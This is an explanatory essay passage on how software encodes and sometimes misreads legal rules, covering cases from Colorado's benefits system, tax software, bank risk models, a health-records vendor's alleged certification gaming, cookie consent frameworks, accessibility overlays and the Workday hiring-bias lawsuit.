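Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but this safeguard failed. Citron blames the failure largely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Automation bias explains only part of what happened in Colorado, because many caseworkers there knew that the system was wrong. They lacked the power to change its rules, so they typed in fictitious data to get around its errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

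Outsiders were even less likely to find a wrong rule. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and some notices gave no reason beyond "Eligibility Denied". EDS had not tested whether the rules matched the law, and Colorado had tried the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide.

The errors came to light because there were so many of them. Newspapers reported on them, the state auditor investigated, a legal group sued on behalf of recipients, and the federal government demanded back more than $10 million in overpaid food stamps. Corrections were slow even after publicity. The *Denver Post* reported on a cancer survivor's difficulties in May 2005, but programmers did not correct the rule involved until March 2007.

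Citron suspects that a less spectacular failure might have stayed hidden, and a case from Florida supports her. State law allowed relatives to apply on behalf of a child, but the state's online application form had no option for this. Because these relatives couldn't apply, they never received a decision they could appeal. Florida agreed to fix the form only after a legal challenge.

Citron accepts that automation saves money, applies the same rule in every case, and spares people a trip to a government office. If that rule is wrong, everyone it covers gets the wrong answer. But correcting one line in a table fixes all later decisions, whereas an agency would have to retrain hundreds of caseworkers to correct a shared misunderstanding.

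Colorado still uses the system. Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020), the antipoverty group that brought the lawsuit, reported that the system was still using out-of-date financial information and giving people wrong deadlines. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes county workers who had to go through as many as 80 screens for a moderately complex application and copy data by hand between them. These complaints are mostly about out-of-date data and slow processing, so the legal rules in the tables may well have improved.

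The fixes have been expensive. Deloitte has maintained the system since 2018, and Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts the state's payments at at least $315 million by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. The contract requires the state to pay for a minimum number of hours whether or not it needs them.

Some states are now trying AI for the same work. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions one state that claims its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". Colorado's programmers could find and correct the entry that set an income limit for cancer patients, but a system that learned its rules from examples may have no such entry.

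### Tax software and the person who signs the return

In the United States, millions of people prepare their tax returns with commercial software. TurboTax is the largest, with about 60% of the market in 2016 against 9% for its nearest competitor. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) points out that TurboTax's lawyers and engineers have to interpret tax law before they can turn it into questions for users.

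Suppose a tax deduction depends on several circumstances, and courts have disagreed about how to weigh them. The software vendor could ask about each circumstance and warn the user that the law is unsettled, or it could ask a single yes-or-no question and enter the result on the return. With the second design, the user sees only the amount and doesn't learn that someone chose between two readings of the law.

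Pasquale accepts that TurboTax has saved taxpayers countless hours, and that even people with complicated returns almost certainly find it easier than working out the tax alone. But he warns that legal software can mislead people about their rights and duties, and that the vendor's terms of service prevent them from claiming compensation.

If a return understates the tax by a large amount, the Internal Revenue Service can add a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Some have tried to do this by blaming their software, which tax lawyers call the "Geithner defense", after a US Treasury secretary who blamed TurboTax for errors in his returns.

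Taxpayers who blame software for errors on their returns rarely succeed. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects "Geithner Defense"* (2010) reports the case of a woman who combined her real estate business expenses with unrelated losses on one form. The Tax Court held that using TurboTax did not excuse her. In a later case, described in Smalley's *Taxpayer cannot blame software*, the court repeated its view that such software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it".

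A 2022 case shows how much checking the court expects. Candice and Randall Busch had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, but when Mrs Busch typed in the amount, their software recorded it as $2,120,125 because, they said, it did not accept cents. This wiped out the couple's taxable income, and the IRS refunded all the tax withheld from their wages. In the opinion, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* (2022), the judge accepted that users may not fully understand a program's limitations, but held that the couple's real mistake was failing to review the return, since even a quick glance would probably have revealed the error.

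There has been at least one exception. The Progressive Accountant's *Man Blaming TurboTax Beats IRS* reports that Kurt Olsen, a government patent attorney, escaped a $1,859 penalty because the court thought he had done all that anyone could reasonably expect. Neither his case nor the Busches' is a precedent for other taxpayers.

The Busches could have noticed a two-million-dollar deduction, but few filers could tell that a vendor had misread a statute, and courts may be more lenient when that happens. Filers who blame software generally do better when the error concerns the correct tax treatment of an item than when it is clerical, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*. People who give a human preparer all the necessary information can usually rely on the preparer's advice to avoid a penalty. In *The TurboTax Defense*,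 Mock and Shurtz argue that courts have missed the chance to explain when people can rely on software in the same way, and that the Treasury should issue rules.

In all these cases the dispute is between the taxpayer and the IRS. The court can correct one return, but the vendor isn't a party, so the ruling doesn't require the vendor to change the question it asks other customers.

### Official answers that simplify the law

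A tax authority's own tool should be safer, because the agency knows the law and has formal authority to issue guidance on it. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) examined the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers a series of questions and gives them an "answer". It covered 55 topics by January 2021 and received more than five million visits in 2020.

The tool grew out of an earlier one for the agency's telephone staff, who had been giving callers inconsistent answers. The IRS concluded that the software made the staff's answers faster, more consistent and more accurate. Blank and Osofsky agree that the public version is often right about simple matters such as filing deadlines. It was less reliable when the law was complicated or unsettled, and its errors could favour either the taxpayer or the IRS.

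In one example, a car salesman wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree. The tool asks whether the degree is a minimum requirement for his work. He answers no, and after a few more questions it tells him the cost is deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others. The tool's answer will not bind the IRS if it challenges his deduction. He will also have trouble using the answer to avoid a negligence penalty, because the tool isn't among the sources the regulations list as support for one of the main defences.

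In another example, a student has a swimming scholarship that requires her to take part in competitions and fundraising events. The tool asks her parents how much of the scholarship is payment for services, they answer "All", and it tells them the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the student would keep it after becoming unable to compete. The tool never asks about this, so the family may pay tax it doesn't owe. The parents have no reason to suspect this error, and the IRS has little reason to look for it.

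Blank and Osofsky call this way of presenting the law "simplexity", which they define in *Simplexity* (2025) as explaining the law clearly and simply without pointing out its underlying complexity or changing the law to remove it. Unlike Colorado's wrong rules, these simplifications are largely deliberate. In ten interviews with federal officials, they heard that users wanted very short answers, and one official said that "people don't read". Agency lawyers approved the content, and officials were confident that it was correct. Some officials also thought that people did not really rely on it.

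The officials have a point about length. Many users can't afford a lawyer, and a short answer that is usually right might help them more than a page of exceptions. But the tool's answer to the salesman could have included a sentence saying that courts disagree about business degrees and still been short. Blank and Osofsky chose their examples to illustrate a problem and did not interview users, so their study doesn't show how often the tool misleads people or how many file incorrect returns as a result.

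Users can see the questions on their own path through the tool, but not the full set of questions and answers. Blank and Osofsky found that no federal agency published an archive of changes to its automated guidance, so a taxpayer who didn't save an answer might be unable to prove later what it was. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies publish the complete decision trees, keep a public archive, and let people use the answers as a defence against penalties. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, writes that people who rely on such guidance still have limited ability to seek legal relief.

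### How banks' models came to stand in for regulation

Bank regulators gave companies much more freedom than benefits agencies or tax authorities do. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they increasingly asked banks to identify and manage their own risks, and large banks could do this only with software. Kenneth Bamberger's "Technologies of Compliance" (2010), which Caroline Bradley reviewed for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, examined the consequences.

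According to Bradley, Bamberger argues that programmers who build compliance systems make choices about what the law means. Regulators may deliberately choose a broad principle over a detailed rule, but the program can only apply rules, so the programmers undo that choice. The several groups of specialists who build the system communicate imperfectly, and a bank's managers may not fully understand how the finished system has changed the law's requirements. All this happens in private, and Bamberger objects to leaving the interpretation of law to "private third-parties invisible to regulators".

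A modeller's choices can change how much capital a bank must hold. Regulators want a bank to have enough capital to survive heavy losses. Many banks estimate their losses with value at risk, the daily loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. The modeller has to choose how much history to use. Suppose that over the last 500 trading days, which were calm, a bank lost more than $10 million on five days. Over the last 1,000 days, which include a slump, it lost more than $30 million on ten days. Its value at risk is $10 million with the shorter history and $30 million with the longer one. If the capital requirement is a fixed multiple of that figure, using the shorter history cuts it by two-thirds. Neither figure measures how large the losses might be on the worst days, when a bank is most likely to fail.

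A 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, the main international agreement on bank capital, let banks use their own models for trading risks. Basel II, completed in 2004, extended this to other risks. *Code, Crash, and Open Source* (Gerding, 2009) describes the result as the outsourcing of financial regulation to risk models.

Regulators trusted the models partly because they trusted the banks. In a study of the market for derivatives that banks trade directly with each other, Lockwood (2017) argues that risk models and other shared practices persuaded regulators that the banks could competently manage their own risks. *When Precision Turns Dangerous* points to a wider belief among regulators that careful analysis could reveal the best way to regulate.

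MacKenzie and a co-author studied the Gaussian copula models that banks used to estimate losses on pools of loans. Many modellers had reservations about these models, but nearly all kept using them, because banks relied on them to communicate, control risk and especially set bonuses. Automation bias can't explain why people kept using models they doubted. Like Colorado's caseworkers, the modellers could doubt the output and still have to work with it, though the modellers also had bonuses at stake.

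Bamberger argues that systems meant to control risk had become a source of it, because they hid important judgements from the managers and regulators who were supposed to supervise them. Bradley cites the Turner Review, a British inquiry into the financial crisis, which noted that regulators had gone along with the market's excessive reliance on complex mathematical models. *When Precision Turns Dangerous* concludes that this kind of regulation made the crisis far more painful than it might have been.

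This argument concerns how the software added to the danger, and none of these works isolates how much of the damage it caused. Basel II can explain only part of the crisis, since US banks had barely begun to apply it in 2008. Bad lending and heavy borrowing would have caused losses under any model. But the models made it harder to see how large the losses could be, and the error became clear only after the losses occurred.

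Bamberger wanted more transparency, regulators with better technical skills, and more room for human judgement. He did not propose that banks give up automation, and Bradley thinks large financial companies are too complex to manage without it. US regulators have since moved some way towards what Bamberger wanted. PYMNTS's *Banks Can't Outsource Judgment to Algorithms* reports that three federal agencies have revised their guidance on models, and that banks must validate and monitor models they buy from vendors as well as their own. A large bank can employ specialists to do this, but a food stamp applicant or tax filer cannot.

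Later research has also found modest benefits from compliance technology. *RegTech* examines how financial firms responded to new requirements for internal controls. The firms invested heavily in hardware and business software, which they also used for other purposes. They saved some money by avoiding customer complaints and misconduct, but not enough to cover the cost. Profits fell, especially at small firms, and the market became more concentrated as acquisitions increased.

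## What happened when software was sold as proof of compliance?

Banks used their risk models to run the business as well as to satisfy regulators, but other organisations have bought software largely because it was supposed to show they had met a requirement. A doctor could point to certified health-records software, a website owner to a consent pop-up, and a shop to a plug-in meant to make its site usable by blind people.

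In all three cases the proof turned out to be weak, but for different reasons. The US government accused eClinicalWorks, a health records vendor, of gaming a certification test. Europe's online advertising industry adopted a convenient reading of consent law and built it into a system used across the web. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said the company accessiBe overstated what its plug-in could do. Preventing gaming requires a better test, and settling a disputed reading of the law requires a ruling, but anyone can check an exaggerated claim by trying the product.

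### Sixteen drug codes

In 2009 the US government began a scheme to pay doctors for using electronic health records. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, offered individual practitioners up to $43,720 over five years, and Medicaid offered up to $63,750 over six. Doctors had to use certified software, and they relied on the certificate because few could inspect the software themselves.

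To get a certificate, a vendor declared that its product met the government's criteria, and an accredited laboratory then tested it by following a script. The scripts were public, which helped honest vendors understand what to build but also let every vendor see exactly what the laboratory would test.

One criterion required software to use RxNorm, a standard vocabulary that identifies each drug, formulation and dosage, when sending prescriptions to pharmacies. The test covered 16 drugs. *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed by the US Department of Justice in May 2017, alleges that eClinicalWorks typed the codes for those 16 drugs directly into the software it submitted, instead of programming it to retrieve any code from the full database. The product passed and received its certificate in July 2013.

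In May 2015 the certification body retested the prescribing function with the same script and the same 16 drugs, so the software passed again. A tester who asked for a drug outside the script would probably have found the problem in either test. The company eventually told the government that it had not sent RxNorm codes with prescriptions before August 2016. It had used other identifiers, and a business partner had warned it that some prescriptions contained drug descriptions that didn't match the codes.

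The rule clearly required the whole vocabulary, so including only 16 codes was not a defensible reading of it. The test checked only a small part of what the rule required, but the certificate covered all of it. Some of New York's bias audits have a related weakness because they rely on invented applicants.

The complaint also describes faults unrelated to rigging the test. If a doctor customised a drug's strength, for example, the software could fail to check for dangerous interactions. Another fault affected a figure that doctors reported to the government, which measured how often they gave patients a summary of a visit. The software counted patients instead of visits. If a doctor saw 100 patients twice each and gave them a summary only the first time, the correct rate would be 50%, but counting patients could produce 100%. An employee who knew about the error wrote, "I'm not sure how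 to justify our numbers on this one."

By November 2016, 39,480 healthcare providers who used the software had declared that they met the scheme's requirements. According to the complaint, the providers did not know that their declarations were false.

eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million. A developer and two project managers agreed to pay another $80,000 between them, which brings the total to the figure in the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The settlement also covered claims that the company had paid customers to recommend its product. No court decided whether any of the allegations were true.

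The certification body did catch one failure, concluding in spring 2015 that the product broke the rules on exporting patient data. But the lawsuit came from Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and share what it recovers. He received about $30 million. The government could pursue the case because it had paid out money based on the certificates, and because the written rule was precise enough to show what was missing. A job applicant who suspects a hiring tool rarely has Delaney's technical knowledge and can't expect a comparable reward.

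The settlement also required the company, for five years, to pay for outside reviews of its quality controls, warn customers about safety problems and give them updated software for free. If customers asked, it had to transfer their data to another vendor without a penalty.

eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor in trouble. A later US Department of Justice complaint accused NextGen Healthcare of false statements connected with the same payments, and another complaint made similar accusations against Modernizing Medicine. The certification scheme itself has changed too. ONC's *Electronic prescribing* (2025), a page from the federal office that runs it, lists "real world testing" among the conditions for prescribing software. This should make it harder for a vendor to keep a certificate for a product that works only on the script.

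### How consent became a button

The law on online consent leaves more room for interpretation than a list of drug codes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and given by a clear affirmative act. EU law also requires consent before a website stores non-essential cookies, such as those that track people for advertising.

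Many website owners handle consent by installing a consent management platform, software that shows visitors a pop-up, records their answer and passes it to advertising companies. Its designers have to decide what counts as an answer and how hard it should be to say no.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined those decisions in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*. In September 2019 they ran a program that visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK, which was still subject to EU law, and collected the pop-ups of five leading platforms from 680 of them. They then checked the pop-ups against three conditions. A visitor had to do something to consent, such as click a button. Refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything. No optional box could be ticked in advance.

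Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, met all three requirements. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and 56% had pre-ticked boxes.

| Platform | Sites examined | Sites that met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| QuantCast | 279 | 73 |
| OneTrust | 165 | 3 |
| Cookiebot | 85 | 2 |
| Crownpeak | 83 | 0 |
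| TrustArc | 68 | 2 |

QuantCast did better largely because none of its pop-ups treated silence as consent. They were still a poor example of informed consent, because a typical one listed 542 companies that might receive the visitor's data.

Some of these designs were plainly unlawful. The GDPR's preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes, so a vendor that used them could not defend them as one reading of the law. A reject button on the second page was easier to defend from the law's wording, because visitors could still refuse, but the UK regulator had already said that this design did not comply.

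Nouwens and colleagues tested how much the design mattered by giving 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them different pop-ups as they used the web. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the acceptance rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. If 50 out of 100 visitors accept when both buttons are on the first page, about 72 would accept when refusing takes an extra click. The consent of those 22 extra people is hard to describe as freely given. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points.

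The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and none lived under the GDPR, so the exact figures may not hold for Europeans. But 93% of interactions with the pop-ups never went beyond the first page, so the contents of that page probably matter a great deal elsewhere too. The program used to survey websites counted clicks but ignored misleading colours and wording, so the share of sites that fully complied with the law was probably below 11.8%.

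Website owners chose many of these settings, but vendors decided which settings to offer. Some platforms let customers select implied consent even after they had set the software to check for visitors from the EU. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell how much of the problem came from owners, vendors or outdated software. They suggested that regulators deal with the vendors, since changes by five companies could correct hundreds of sites.

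### The coded signal in court

After a visitor clicks, the answer has to reach the companies that want to use the data. IAB Europe, an online advertising industry association, wrote the Transparency and Consent Framework for this purpose. Under the framework, a consent platform converts the visitor's choices into a line of characters called a TC String. Advertising companies receive the string when they bid in near-instant automated auctions to show that visitor an advertisement, and they treat it as a record of what the visitor agreed to.

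IAB Europe argued that it only offered the industry a standard, that the string was not personal data, and that it was not a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed. This reading was convenient for IAB Europe, because it would have had no duties as a controller towards the people whose choices its rules encoded. But IAB Europe defended its reading openly, which was not the case with the 16 drug codes.

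After complaints that began in 2019, the Belgian regulator rejected it. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022) explains that companies could link the string to a visitor's IP address, which made the visitor identifiable. The regulator held IAB Europe responsible as a controller and found that it had no legal basis for processing the strings. It also found the information in the pop-ups "too generic and vague" for people to understand what would happen to their data, and was not satisfied that anyone adequately checked whether the recorded choices were valid. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan to fix the framework.

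IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which referred two questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the Court held that a TC String is personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, connect it to an identifier such as an IP address, even though IAB Europe cannot do this without help from others. The Court also held that an industry body is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and determines, together with its members, why and how it happens. But this responsibility does not automatically extend to what other companies do with the data afterwards, such as targeting advertisements.

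Both sides welcomed the Market Court's judgment of 14 May 2025. IAB Europe (2025) announced that the court had annulled the regulator's decision and confirmed the association's "limited role". Debusseré and Roex, who represented the complainants, insist in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court annulled only three points.

The Brussels Market Court found that the Belgian Data Protection Authority had not properly explained why the string was personal data, so the court supplied the reasoning itself and reached the same conclusion. The regulator's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court annulled the decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine. Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025), a law firm's analysis, also describes the court as replacing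 the decision while endorsing most of its findings. The court did side with IAB Europe on one substantive point, refusing to hold it responsible for processing that takes place entirely within the auction system.

The court also rejected the argument that the framework was merely a standard. It reasoned, in a passage translated by Debusseré and Roex, that companies are free to join but must then process data as the framework requires, and that IAB Europe can enforce those rules. The court therefore treated IAB Europe's practical authority over what consent meant in the system as a reason to give it legal responsibility.

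The interpretation could be corrected because it was public and applied to everyone who used the framework. People could complain to a regulator without learning how each advertiser had programmed its software, and one ruling could settle the status of every TC String. But the judgment came about six years after the first complaints. The regulator approved IAB Europe's plan in January 2023, then suspended it two months later because of another appeal. The plan was still on hold on the day of the judgment, though IAB Europe said it could make the necessary changes quickly.

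### What an accessibility checker can test

Web accessibility has a more detailed standard than consent does. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which contain "success criteria" at three levels, called A, AA and AAA. US rules for government websites use level AA, which a site reaches only if it meets every applicable criterion at levels A and AA.

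Automated checkers scan a page's code for accessibility failures. Judis's *WCAG success criteria that can't be autmatically tested* gives examples of what they cannot test. A checker can detect that an image lacks the text description a blind person's screen reader would read aloud, but it cannot determine whether an existing description is meaningful. It can also determine the order in which the code presents a page's contents, but a person has to decide whether that order makes sense.

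Estimates of how much a checker covers vary widely. Deque, which sells one, reports that automated tests found 57.38% of the issues in its study, though it acknowledges that people in the industry usually put coverage at 20% to 30%. The lower figures normally refer to the share of criteria that a tool can test. Suppose a page has 100 errors, of which 60 involve text too faint to read and the other 40 fall under nine other criteria. A checker that detects only faint text covers one of the ten criteria, or 10%, but finds 60% of the errors. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number, even if the 40 missed errors include an order form that nobody can submit without a mouse.

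Independent tests can produce much less flattering results. In *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat*, Roselli (2025) compared several tools with his own manual review, which found almost seven and a half times as many issues as the best tool. He also quotes an older analysis in which tools could not meaningfully test nine of the level A and AA criteria, and a person had to verify their results on another 13. Shared test rules can help checkers give consistent results, but a person still has to judge whether a description matches the image.

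Checkers are still useful. The Scottish Government's *Automated and manual testing* recommends them because they can scan a set of pages in minutes, at any point in a project. A developer who fixes what a checker finds will have a better website, but it is a mistake to treat a clean report as proof that the site meets the standard.

### "Compliance" for $490 a year

accessiBe sold something more ambitious than a checker. Its accessWidget is an overlay, a plug-in that changes how a page looks and works in the visitor's browser without permanently altering the site's code. The owner of the site adds one line of code. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe claimed that this met 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, and that its AI would take care of the other 70% within 48 hours. It also promised to scan the site again every day so that new content would comply. The standard plan cost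 $490 a year.

The FTC alleged that many sites with accessiBe's plug-in still failed basic criteria. On one restaurant's page, a screen reader would have described a picture of meat as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A checker that tested only whether the picture had a description would have passed it. Elsewhere, a five-star rating was labelled as a "previous" button, and keyboard users could not change the month in a reservation form. The company's own testers found errors on nearly all the sites they examined by hand.

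These failures, such as describing a steak as "brown bread", were clear under an ordinary reading of WCAG. The complaint was that accessiBe had advertised a result its software did not reliably deliver. It had also paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including one that cost $1,900.

The accessiBe plug-in did not always protect the website owners who bought it for that purpose. The law firm Fredrikson reports that scores of companies using it have been sued over inaccessible websites.

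The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 April 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has reliable evidence. The evidence must be tests or other research that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Before a customer pays, accessiBe must also disclose that the plug-in will not fix pages on other companies' domains, which might include the checkout page. The order lasts at least 20 years. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

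The FTC could act without deciding what accessibility ought to mean, because an outside body had written the standard and accessiBe had publicly promised to meet it. The websites were also public, so investigators could test them with a screen reader and a keyboard, without access to accessiBe's code.

But the FTC's order deals with what accessiBe tells its customers. It does not require the company to repair any website, and any refunds would go to the businesses that bought the plug-in. During the public comment period, at least one person wrote to the FTC about how deceptive advertising of accessibility products harms blind people. The agency thanked the writer and made the order final without changes.

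## Who is liable when a tool misreads a standard?

A shop that installed accessiBe's plug-in was still responsible for its own website, and an employer that buys hiring software is usually still responsible for how it screens applicants. If the software wrongly screens out older applicants, they will normally sue the employer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that employment lawyers and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission expect employers to check a vendor's tool for bias themselves. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

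Vendors' contracts also shift the risk to users. Fairlearn comes under the MIT licence, which offers software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". IBM's AI Fairness 360 comes under the Apache licence, which makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing" it. The data scientist who took an 80% threshold from that toolkit could hardly expect IBM to pay if the threshold didn't suit the task.

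Developers of free toolkits could not reasonably cover the losses of everyone who downloads them. Paying customers can negotiate for more protection, but business software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes, often at about a year's fees. Suppose an employer pays $60,000 a year for a screening tool and then $2 million to settle a discrimination case that the tool caused. Under such a cap, the employer could recover at most $60,000, or 3% of the settlement, from the vendor that chose the metric.

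An auditor usually answers only to its client, and only for the tool, data and metric the client asked it to examine. New York City's hiring law puts its duties on employers, so if an auditor calculates a bias ratio by dividing by the wrong group's rate, the employer would pay any fine.

A contract can divide the cost only among the companies that signed it. A rejected job applicant did not sign it, so she might still be able to sue the vendor under discrimination law. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is testing whether US law allows this.

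### Can a software vendor be an "employer"?

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

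The court dismissed Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024, partly because he had not alleged whether its hiring tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). He amended the complaint, and in July Judge Rita Lin let much of it proceed.

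The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on the federal laws on discrimination by race, age and disability, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer hands it a traditional employer function, such as hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. If he can prove that, Workday can be liable as an employer even though it never had a job to offer him.

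Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Lin compared it to the administrator of a retirement plan in an older case. The administrator was liable as the employer's agent for using life expectancy tables that gave men higher payments than women. She reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

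She also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the vendor weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be.

The ruling covers only vendors whose tools take part in deciding whom to reject. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the employer has made the decision, and neither the spreadsheet vendor nor the email service that delivers the rejections is its agent. This limit matches liability fairly well to who interprets the standard in practice, since a vendor becomes answerable when it supplies the rule as well as the means of applying it. However, it also gives vendors a reason to present every criterion as the customer's choice while supplying defaults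 that most customers will keep.

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. At this stage she had to assume his factual allegations were true, so the ruling lets him try to prove his remaining claims but doesn't establish that Workday's tools discriminate. Other courts don't have to follow it.

### What counts as a recommendation?

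In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other people over 40 to join Mobley's age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers applicants since September 2020 who "were denied employment recommendations". Workday replied that nobody qualified because it made no recommendations.

But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The judge thought that a "low" score could count as the denial of a recommendation. She did not decide whether any score below "strong" would, and told both sides to try to agree on a definition. Suppose that of 1,000 older applicants, 200 score "strong", 300 "good", 300 "fair" and 200 "low". If only "low" counts, 200 of them can join the lawsuit, but if everything below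 "strong" counts, 800 can. Labels that Workday wrote for recruiters could therefore help determine who can challenge the tool.

The order excludes anyone whom the software screened only on criteria that the employer alone chose. It also describes a term in Workday's customer contracts under which Workday stores applicants' confidential personal data but may look at it only under a court order. The term protects applicants' privacy, but it may also stop Workday, which controls the tool, from checking how the tool treats real people.

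### The case in late 2026

Workday has also disputed the meaning of the age discrimination statute, arguing in January 2026 that it protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts had read the statute that way. The California court had taken the opposite view in 2017, but Workday argued that this decision had been undermined by *Loper Bright*, the ruling that ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

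In March, Judge Lin let the age claims continue but dismissed the claims under California law and the federal disability statute, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). On 22 June, after the plaintiffs had a chance to amend, she let claims under both laws proceed. Sellers explains that the judge held California law could apply even to out-of-state applicants because Workday had allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. In the disability claim, the plaintiffs allege that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

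More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to split it into individual cases and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday contends that, for the overwhelming majority of these people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

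People's own experiences are a poor way to find out whether the features made a difference, although that comparison would matter a great deal if it showed that they made none. Suppose a tool halves an older applicant's chance of an interview from 2% to 1%. Someone who sends 20 applications would get no interviews about 67% of the time without the tool and about 82% of the time with it, so most people would report rejection or silence either way. Only records of many applicants, including their ages, could reveal the difference, and Workday says the data it had to hand over contains no ages.

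The hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. If Workday succeeds, people will have to pursue their age claims one by one, which few are likely to do over a job they might not have got anyway. They can't expect much help from the federal government. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a record of the case, shows that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but the commission has since stopped investigating complaints of disparate impact.

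### When every component passes

One of the disputed products, HiredScore, came from a company that Workday bought. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but in July 2025 Judge Lin included people who had applied to employers using it in the case for the time being. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that hiring systems now often combine parts from several companies, and that discrimination can come from the combination.

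A hiring system might have three parts. A parser extracts information from CVs, and its builder considers it fair because it ignores race and sex. A ranking algorithm is designed to produce equal selection rates. The employer then sets a cut-off that satisfies the four-fifths rule. Each party can claim to have met its own definition of fairness, but nobody has chosen a definition for the whole system.

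The whole process can fail even if everyone uses the same metric. In the example below, 100 people from each of two groups apply, and every step passes the four-fifths rule.

| Step | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser reads the CV correctly | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.89 |
| Ranking algorithm puts the applicant on a longlist | 45 of 90 | 36 of 80 | 0.90 |
| Applicant scores above the employer's cut-off | 18 of 45 | 12 of 36 | 0.83 |
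| Whole process | 18 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.67 |

The ratios multiply, so three small gaps become a large one. If the parser's vendor reports only that its product ignores race, and the other vendor reports an error rate, the employer can't calculate the combined gap.

Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a fictional case in which an employer licenses a platform to screen job applicants. Eighteen months later, the vendor buys the company that built the platform's matching model. The version in use no longer matches the one in the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the system is filtering out certain groups, the vendor blames the employer's cut-off, which the employer based on the vendor's advice. The employer blames the model. Even if they found the cause, the employer couldn't change the model and the vendor couldn't change the employer's settings, and no contract obliges them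 to coordinate.

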